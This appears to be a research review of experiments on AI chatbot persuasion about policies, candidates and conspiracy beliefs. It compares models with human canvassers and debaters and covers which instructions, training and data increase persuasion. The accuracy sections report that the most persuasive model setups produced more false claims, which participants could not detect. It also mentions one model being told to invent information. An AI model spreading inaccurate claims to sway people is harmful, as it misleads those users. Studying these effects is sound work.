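The participants in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* may have been unusually receptive. According to the methods text in its peer review file, Lin and colleagues told them that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. But Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. The discrepancy matters because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot shifted attitudes only half as far when participants could read its instructions. A campaign that has to disclose whom its chatbot works for might therefore get smaller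 effects than Lin and colleagues did. In exploratory analyses, they also found larger effects among people who trusted AI and smaller ones among people more involved in politics.

### The comparison with advertisements

Lin and colleagues compared their results with advertising effects from earlier experiments because they did not show anyone an advertisement themselves. The comparison depends heavily on which American figure one uses. In Hewitt and colleagues' archive, the average advertisement moved candidate ratings by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. The 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters is nearly five times that, but the advertising figure averages over supporters and opponents. The 1.4-point estimate for a single model also averages over both groups. It is less than twice the 2020 advertising effect and barely larger than the 1.2 points by which the average advertisement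 moved candidate ratings in 2016.

During peer review, Lin and colleagues proposed describing their effects as "not that much larger" than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American presidential election. Chen, Kalla and Le object to the comparison because the earlier experiments used different participants in different settings.

### Why Americans moved less

Americans' preferences moved less than a third as far as those of Canadians and Poles, possibly because of party loyalty. Many Americans started at one end of the scale and stayed near it. In the US, participants' preferences before the conversation and the model they talked to accounted for 94% of the variation in their preferences afterwards, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland.

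Likely Trump voters moved only 3.9 points towards Harris after hearing arguments for her, although they had nearly the whole scale available to them. Lack of room to move therefore does not fully explain why they moved so little. If loyalty explains it, it must do so by making people give less weight to what they hear, since it did not completely stop these voters from moving.

Lin and colleagues instead suggest that prior knowledge explains the difference. By 2024 Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and a fair amount about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. Voters abroad may have had more to learn about their candidates. In Canada, Carney had entered electoral politics only in the year of the election, and in Poland, Nawrocki had never held elected office.

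The same team also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, in the week before the 2024 election. It had only 501 participants, but some were in a control group. Strong opponents who talked with a model arguing for the measure ended up 14.8 points more favourable than strong opponents in the control group (interval 6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters who talked with a model arguing against it moved 5.6 points against it (2.3 to 8.9). People with less extreme views had no control group, but those who talked with the model arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked with the model arguing against it, or about 11 points in each direction.

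Americans are therefore not generally hard to persuade, and the small effect is specific to a presidential election. Party loyalty and prior knowledge could each explain the difference, because a ballot measure on psychedelics has no party label and most voters know little about it. The Canadian and Polish results fit the knowledge explanation somewhat better, since those elections had parties too. But Canadians and Poles may also be less attached to their parties than Americans are, and the experiments did not vary loyalty and knowledge separately. A better test would have a model argue for little-known candidates, whose party labels are shown, in an American race that gets hardly any coverage. If voters moved by five points there, prior knowledge would be the better explanation for the presidential result.

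### A chatbot and a campaign video in one survey

Chen, Kalla and Le directly compared conversations with language models to a campaign video. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants in total. In the first, run in August 2025, some people watched a 43-second video in which an advocate argued that immigrants living in the country illegally should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others chatted with one of four models that argued for the same policy, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

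The advocate's video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3, or 1.5 times as much. The standard errors are 1.3 and 0.9 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On the full five-answer scale, the effects were 0.415 and 0.569 of a step, equivalent to about 10 and 14 points on a 100-point scale, and the ratio was 1.4. All four models raised support more than the video did, from 18.8 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4 to 22.4 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

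In the minimum wage comparison, participants who should have seen a video arguing against an increase saw a blank page because of a technical fault, so the researchers moved them into the control group. For a human benchmark, Chen, Kalla and Le used their earlier study, in which such a video had moved 9.7 people in a hundred. But the new participants were, among other things, more liberal and more Democratic than the earlier ones. The researchers therefore gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which lowered the video's estimated effect to 5.9 people in a hundred. The chatbots moved 13.6 in a hundred, 2.3 times the adjusted estimate for the video.

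This ratio is much less reliable than the one for immigration. Without the reweighting, it would be 1.4. The reweighting works only if the two groups of participants don't differ in some other way that affects how easily they change their minds. The standard error also fell from 1.6 to 0.8 people in a hundred, although reweighting usually makes an estimate less precise.

In the second experiment, in November 2025, 6,157 participants talked only with newer models, not with human persuaders, and the models always argued against the participant's existing view. The average effect ranged from 11.8 people in a hundred for Grok 4 to 18.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model had a larger effect when arguing for the higher minimum wage or the tuition policy than against them. Chen, Kalla and Le could not tell whether this was because the models argue better for liberal policies or because the people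 who opposed those policies were easier to persuade.

Even the immigration result doesn't show that a model argues better than a person given the same opportunity. The median conversation had seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot, and the survey allowed more than eight minutes for it. A 43-second video contains just over 100 words at an ordinary speaking pace, so the chatbot used about six times as many words to get one and a half times the effect. An advocate who could answer questions for eight minutes might have matched the chatbot. The difference may not matter to a campaign that can get people to chat for that long, but watching a video takes much less time and effort.

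### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

In 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders and language models held the same kind of typed conversation with British participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions before and after the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini.

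The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They recruited 132 ordinary people online, then ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also hired 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, and the best performer won £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Finally, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

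The table gives each group's effect compared with a neutral chat, in points on the 0 to 100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the AI's effect divided by the human effect.

| Human persuaders | Human effect | AI's lead over them | AI effect ÷ human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) | 1.9 |
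| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) | 1.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) | 1.4 |

The AI moved opinion by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did. The best individual, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. The AI also led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human, depending on the group.

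Typed conversation suits a language model. The AI answered in under a second, with messages averaging 294 words. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, because they could not paste in prepared text or start typing before the participant had replied. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The canvassers were at a further disadvantage because they were fundraisers, who don't usually argue about government policy in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that the persuaders were strangers to the participants, so the result may not hold against someone the participant knows and trusts.

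### From a paid chat to the doorstep

The canvassers' result helps to explain why AI experiments and campaign experiments seem to find such different effects. The canvassers moved opinions on policy by 6.9 points without AI. Late in American general elections, canvassers and callers changed the choice of candidate by an average of only 0.58 percentage points. Most of the gap between a large effect and almost none therefore exists even when all the persuaders are human.

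The two kinds of experiment differ in setting, medium, country and what they measured, and the last of these probably matters most. The immigration video moved opinion on a policy by about 10 points out of 100, while the average campaign advertisement moved ratings of presidential candidates by about one point. In both cases, Americans taking a survey watched a short video and answered questions straight afterwards. The effect thus seems to be about a tenth as large for a presidential candidate as for a policy. One video on one policy isn't enough to establish the exact ratio, but AI conversations show a similar drop, from about 14 points on the tuition policy to 1.4 points on Harris and Trump.

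The setting also matters. Deep canvassing on the doorstep changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, or 2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. That is less than a third of the effect the British canvassers had in a paid chat. Part of this difference is due to time, because the canvassing researchers measured opinions well after the visit. The topics also differed, and doorstep conversations that used only arguments had no effect. However, campaign contact on ballot measures moves about 3.2 voters in a hundred. An ordinary setting and some delay might therefore reduce a human persuader's effect on an issue to about a third of its size in a paid chat, though anything from zero to a half would fit the evidence.

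Together, the two reductions would shrink the 6.9-point effect to a third, or 2.3 points, and then to a tenth of that, or about 0.2 points, which is well within the margin of error of the field experiments on candidate choice. This estimate is rough because it mixes agreement scales with votes and assumes that the two reductions are independent. But it shows that both findings can be right, with policy opinions moving by seven points in a paid chat and doorstep canvassing changing almost no votes.

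The medium and the country seem to explain less. If typing held the canvassers back, they would have done even better in person, and the gap between the two settings would have been larger. Country matters little for opinions on policy, which AI moved by about 13 points in Britain and 14 in the United States, but the Canadian and Polish results suggest it may matter a lot for opinions of candidates. The minimal-effects baseline comes almost entirely from American campaigns, however, so we can't tell from it how far a human canvasser would have moved the same Canadians or Poles.

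The American results in the three-country study were about what political scientists would have expected from a canvasser, although David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the findings go against the prevailing view that political opinions are extremely hard to change. Lin and colleagues held their American conversations more than two months before election day and asked about voting intentions immediately afterwards. Human campaigns that contact voters that early change about two votes in a hundred when researchers measure the effect straight away. After talking with the pro-Harris model, 2.1 more people in a hundred said they would vote for Harris, and after talking with the pro-Trump model, 1.4 more said they would vote for Trump.

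When AI and humans have tried to persuade similar people in the same survey, recent models have usually been 1.4 to 2.7 times as effective. The lower ratios come from comparisons with the best-prepared humans and with the campaign video. This advantage is real but far smaller than the difference between ten points and nothing. If AI kept its 1.9-fold advantage over professional canvassers in the last two months of an American general election, its effect would be about 1.1 points, with an upper limit of roughly 3, compared with 0.58 for the canvassers. On a ballot measure, its effect would be about 6 points, compared with 3.2 for human campaigns, which is enough to change the result of a close vote. Both estimates apply only to people who take part in the conversation, and they assume that voters would keep reading 300-word replies without being paid to take a survey.

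## What makes AI persuasion stronger

AI could become more persuasive as developers build larger models, train them to persuade, give them better instructions or supply them with personal data. Researchers have tested each of these changes by randomly assigning participants to different models or to different versions of the same model.

### Model size

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues and ran a survey experiment with 25,982 people. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of the two largest, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, so the researchers assumed that each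 had 300 billion parameters.

A preprint of the study, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), reports that a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters raises that logarithm by 2.3, so it adds 1.26 × 2.3 = 2.9 points.

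On a logarithmic curve, the gain depends on how many times larger the model becomes. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and going from 70 billion to 700 billion adds another 2.9. Adding the same 63 billion parameters as in the first step to a 700-billion-parameter model would add only about 0.1 points.

Even this curve may overstate how much more persuasive larger models are. The researchers scored each model on whether its messages were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The smallest models often failed at this, and once the researchers adjusted for it, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this measure. Neither was significantly more persuasive than Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters.

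The researchers had not planned the adjustment in advance, and coherence may be a proxy for other abilities that also improve with size. But the comparison with Qwen1.5-7B doesn't depend on the adjustment, and it suggests that size has little effect on how persuasive a single message is once a model can write a competent one.

Model size could matter more in a conversation, where the model has to answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* tested this with 19 models and 707 political issues. It collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in Britain, some of whom took part more than once. On average, the conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points on the 0 to 100 scale. The table shows how many points several changes added.

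| Change | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a single message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Conversation instead of a single message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (small open model) | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade most (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
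| Ten times as much training compute (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal data | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and it grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Across models of very different sizes, the persuasive effect grew by an average of 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute (interval 1.1 to 2.1), but most of the improvement came among the small models. From the smallest Qwen model to one with 32 billion parameters, compute rose about 107-fold and the effect rose from 1.2 to 7.4 points. From that model to Meta's largest Llama model, compute rose another 47-fold, but the effect reached only 8.7 points.

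Among commercial models, the estimated gain in persuasion from ten times the compute was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Companies train these models differently, which could hide an effect of size. Still, the experiments provide little evidence that scaling up today's largest models would make them much more persuasive.

### Conversation or a single message

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models were about 50% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The paper reports a gain of 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, but its own figures for GPT-4o (6.1 points for the message and 2.9 more for conversation) give a gain of 48%.

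Argyle and colleagues found no clear gain in persuasion from conversation. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in a generic message, a message tailored to the participant or a six-turn conversation. The fourth approach was a "motivational interview", which asks people to find their own reasons to change their minds. The approaches mostly moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 points. The interview was often the weakest and had no detectable effect on views about immigration.

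Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points between approaches, so they should have noticed a gain of three points from conversation. But their messages had smaller effects. If conversation increases a message's effect by half, it would have added only about 1.2 to 2 points in their experiments, which they could have missed.

The content of the conversations may also explain the different results. Argyle and colleagues checked that GPT-4 made largely the same core arguments in every version, to isolate the effect of interacting. Their result suggests that exchanging messages adds little if the participant learns nothing more from it. In the British experiments, a longer conversation let the model say much more than it could in 200 words.

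### Training a model to persuade

The British researchers tried two kinds of post-training. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations with known results. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

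The paper's headline figure for post-training, a gain of up to 51%, comes from this one small model. The same method added 28% for the largest Llama model and about 6% for commercial models. The researchers suggest that choosing among a commercial model's replies helps little because the replies are so similar. Post-training may therefore do more to give people with modest computers access to persuasive models than to make the best models more persuasive.

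However, the training that companies do themselves can have a larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, even though the researchers treat the two as the same size. They estimate that a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training made GPT-4o more persuasive.

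### Telling the model how to argue

The British researchers also gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence increased the effect by 27%, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Telling it to use storytelling made no difference, and appealing to the participant's moral values reduced the effect by 0.8 points.

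Deep canvassing did worst, at 1.5 points below the basic instruction. In door-to-door conversations, by contrast, sharing stories without judgment changed attitudes and arguments alone did not. People may not believe that a chatbot empathises with them, and it has no experiences of its own to share. The topics also differed, since the door-to-door conversations were about prejudice towards particular groups and the British chatbot conversations covered hundreds of policies.

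Chen, Kalla and Le retested the instruction to use facts and evidence, with the same wording and newer models, and found no overall gain. In their first experiment, chatbots given the instruction raised support for the immigration policy by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for chatbots without it. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.9 points with the instruction and 13.3 without it.

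The results depended on the model. In the second experiment, the instruction reduced GPT-5's effect from 20.4 people in a hundred to 11.0, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7. The drop for GPT is more convincing because GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive in the first experiment, going from 17.1 to 12.7. The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their margins of error.

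GPT-5 may have lost a useful strategy when it was instructed to concentrate on evidence. Without that instruction, it often urged participants to do something outside the chat, such as calling their state representative. Chen, Kalla and Le had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, and calls to action had the strongest association with opinion change. This doesn't show that calls to action changed opinions, because a chatbot may suggest calling a representative once the participant already seems convinced.

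An instruction that helped models from 2024 and early 2025 may therefore be unnecessary or harmful for later ones. Some newer models may already use plenty of facts when told only to persuade.

### Personal data

Many people worry that AI will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each person. The British researchers tested three ways of using such data. The simplest gave the model the participant's opinion and their own explanation of it. The other two also used details such as age, education and party, either during training or to choose among replies. Personal data added an average of 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method added as much as one point.

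Argyle and colleagues' tailored messages were not clearly better than generic ones either. But Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that personal data had a considerable effect in an experiment where 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded 64.4% of the time when it had personal information. Its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without that information.

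These two figures appear to describe the same result. If two persuaders are equally likely to do better, the odds are 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, which is a probability of 64.4%. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the effect as an "81.7% higher chance", but a rise from 50% to 64.4% makes success only 29% more likely.

The 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to humans without it, so some of the difference may come from GPT-4 itself. Measuring the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it.

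*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed. Some studies find that messages matched to people's personalities or values do better, while other large studies find little benefit. We would expect the average benefit to be small if people mostly respond to the same arguments. If one argument for a road charge works best on nearly everyone, knowing a driver's age and party will rarely lead a model to choose a different one. Participants also tell the model what they care about during a conversation, so even a model given no personal data beforehand can adapt.

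### The number of claims

The British researchers argue that claim density explains why some models and instructions are more persuasive than others. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion (interval 0.2 to 0.4). Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effects across all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models.

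Making more claims does not always make a model more persuasive. In the third British experiment, models told to stress that other people agreed with the position made 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 for models given the basic instruction, but they moved opinion by 0.9 points less. The content of the claims must matter as well as their number.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the account more directly in their 2026 experiments with debaters. For a random subset of participants, they limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. The number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the effect fell by 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6).

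Participants exchanged about as many messages with the slower AI as with the unrestricted one, so it did not lose their interest. But they rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation were only 6 or 7 points lower. We would expect this pattern if AI persuades mainly by supplying information.

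The experiment shows that AI needs long or fast messages to beat the best human persuaders. It doesn't show that the number of claims is the reason, because the restrictions also meant that participants read fewer words, waited longer and had more time to think of objections. In a statistical comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but nobody varied the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

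The debaters' results suggest that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasion. Coaching raised the number of claims they made per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they did something else well.

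Chen, Kalla and Le's ratings also fit the account poorly, since they showed no association between opinion change and how prominently a chatbot used named sources and numbers. But the ratings measured prominence rather than the number of claims, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

Even if claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might change a person's mind slightly, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to that person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters because if people respond to the number of claims, a persuader could succeed with a long list of bad ones. The account also concerns opinions, and providing information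 seems to do little to make people act.

### The cost in accuracy

The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and the model rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

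When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August version, but its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower.

The researchers then picked out the 500 conversations they predicted would be most persuasive, based on the model, training, instruction and use of personal data. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The AI made an average of 22.5 claims in each of them, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in the average conversation. A participant in one of these conversations therefore read about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about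 one in the average conversation.

False claims do not seem to make these conversations more persuasive. The largest Llama model was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 claims instead of five may make more false ones because it runs out of claims it can make accurately.

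Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. In the debater experiments, the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants felt they had learned as much from the false ones.

Honesty therefore doesn't obviously make a persuader less effective, and being careless with facts does little to reduce persuasion. A persuasive model can be accurate. Some of the AI models in the debater experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive.

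### Whether better models will persuade more

Future models may well be more persuasive in each conversation. The two versions of GPT-4o show that a company can make a model considerably more persuasive in seven months without making it larger. The reward model might also work better if it were used to choose between different strategies, since the researchers only used it to choose between replies written under the same instruction.

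But adding claims probably brings diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI in the 2026 debater experiments made about 37 claims per conversation and moved opinion by about 13 points. The most persuasive conversations in the earlier British experiments had 22.5 claims and moved it by 15.9 points. The experiments covered different issues, so the smaller effect doesn't mean that models have become less persuasive, but it suggests that each extra claim won't keep adding 0.3 points indefinitely.

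One limit on AI persuasion is how much people will read. Participants in the debater experiments read roughly 1,900 words from the AI per conversation (about six and a half messages of 294 words each), which takes about eight minutes at an ordinary reading speed. Tripling the number of claims at the same length per claim would mean about 24 minutes of reading, which few people would do without payment. A better model could choose its claims more carefully within that limit.

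People's existing opinions also limit how much AI can persuade them, since someone who already agrees has little room to move. In the debater experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who were initially fairly favourable. The lead was also smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

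The averaging model that helped explain the small effects of campaigns also shows why knowledge matters. Suppose a voter has already heard some claims, and a chatbot adds more that each score 100.

| What the voter has already heard | Opinion after 12 claims | Opinion after 36 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 items averaging 50 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| 1,000 items averaging 50 | 50.6 | 51.7 |

Tripling the number of claims adds almost eight points to the effect on the first voter but only about one to the effect on the second. Making AI more persuasive should therefore increase its effect most on unfamiliar policies and little-known candidates, where its effects are already largest, and least in a presidential race.

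The most persuasive conversations in the British experiments had an effect 69% larger than the average. The same improvement in an American presidential election would raise the effect of one conversation from about 1.4 points to 2.4 on the candidate scale. The 2.4 figure is probably too high, because the models in the 2024 election experiment already had instructions to argue from facts.

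## Lasting reductions in conspiracy belief

Conspiracy theories explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. Many psychologists have expected these beliefs to resist evidence because they may satisfy a need for certainty or control, which would give believers a motive to dismiss counterarguments. Earlier attempts to weaken these beliefs gave little reason to doubt this. About half of the interventions in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a 2023 systematic review, were priming tasks, such as exercises that encourage analytical thinking, and their effects were mostly small.

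There were hints, though, that argument could work. In *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (2016), Orosz, Krekó and colleagues tested three approaches on 813 Hungarians. Rational counterarguments and ridicule reduced belief, but encouraging empathy with the people the theories accuse did not.

### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were too general. Two people may believe that the moon landing was faked for different reasons, and a standard fact sheet may address neither person's reasons. A language model can respond to the reasons each person gives.

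Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to believe it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded people who rated it below 50. A random 60% of participants then had a three-round conversation with the model, which was given their explanation and instructed to talk them out of the belief. The control group chatted with it about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and everyone knew they were talking to an AI. Participants rated the same sentence again immediately afterwards, and those in the first experiment also rated it ten days and two months later.

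In the first experiment, with 774 American believers, the conversation reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did (interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, with about 1,400, the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7). The article's headline figure, a 20% reduction, is relative to the initial rating, so someone who started at 80 would end at about 64. In the first experiment, 27% of the treated participants ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they no longer believed the theory, compared with 2% of the control group. Most of the other treated participants became less sure.

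Belief hardly changed between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, moving by an estimated 0.03 points, with an interval of about 2.3 points either way. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

The conversation also reduced belief in conspiracy theories it had not covered. Average belief in 15 other well-known theories fell by 3.1 points among treated participants and rose by 1.6 in the control group. Two months later, the treated group's average was still 2.5 points below its starting level. In the second experiment, treated participants said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their intention to join a protest in support of the theory did not fall significantly, but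 few had intended to join one beforehand.

A few participants named a plot that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, and their belief in it did not fall. There were too few of them to prove much, but the result suggests that the model did not simply reduce belief in whatever participants named. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 as true.

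In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and that a merging error had put stray rows into the public data. In September Costello and colleagues published corrected data, with 96 fewer participants. The reduction is still about 20% and still lasts two months, but the exact figures above come from the original version and may shift slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two of their own experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

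### Taking the conversation apart

A conversation with a model has many features that might persuade people, including its evidence, politeness, length, and the apparent neutrality of a machine. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time to find out which ones matter. The table shows how far belief fell in each version of their first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

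| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points, with 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Original procedure | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Belief rated before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
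| Participants' own evidence left out of the rated sentence | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without evidence, the model still described the theory as false, but it used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as a request to think of the victims of September 11. The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoned argument together, so the experiment cannot show which of the three matters most.

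The other versions had only about 130 to 160 participants each, too few to detect a difference of less than six or seven points, so politeness or apparent neutrality could still contribute to the effect. The evidence on length is firmer. Shortening the replies halved the word count and cut the number of claims from 26 to 18 per conversation, yet the estimated effect was slightly larger, and shorter replies are unlikely to have reduced it by more than 1.5 points. Claim density, which seems to matter in conversations about policy, may matter less once a model has answered the believer's main reasons.

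A second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 participants, compared the conversation with a single message written for the individual. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. Relative to the unrelated chat, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (58% to 101%).

Language models can also reduce conspiracy belief by means other than presenting facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested conversations about events so recent that there was little evidence to cite. They recruited 472 people within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 people about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points, respectively,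 compared with an unrelated chat. Reading a list of the known facts reduced it by only about one point.

In the conversations about Trump, the model focused less on rebuttal than it does with older theories and more on how little anyone yet knew. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* also found that believers were less convinced of their theory after a chatbot prompted them to reflect on its uncertainties. Reasoning about what the evidence can support therefore seems to weaken belief by itself, though about half as much as a full rebuttal does.

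The evidence is less clear on whether a debunking conversation protects people against later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police arrested a suspect in a second attempt. People who had been through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people. But in the Kirk experiment's preregistered follow-up about a later church shooting in Michigan, the treated group was no less likely to suspect a conspiracy (a difference of 0.5 points, interval −2.4 to 3.3). Its general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower, which was only just statistically significant.

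### Whether it helps to be a machine

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points overall. They told some of the 955 participants that they were talking to an expert instead of an AI, and this made no detectable difference. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people regarding a chatbot as an impartial authority.

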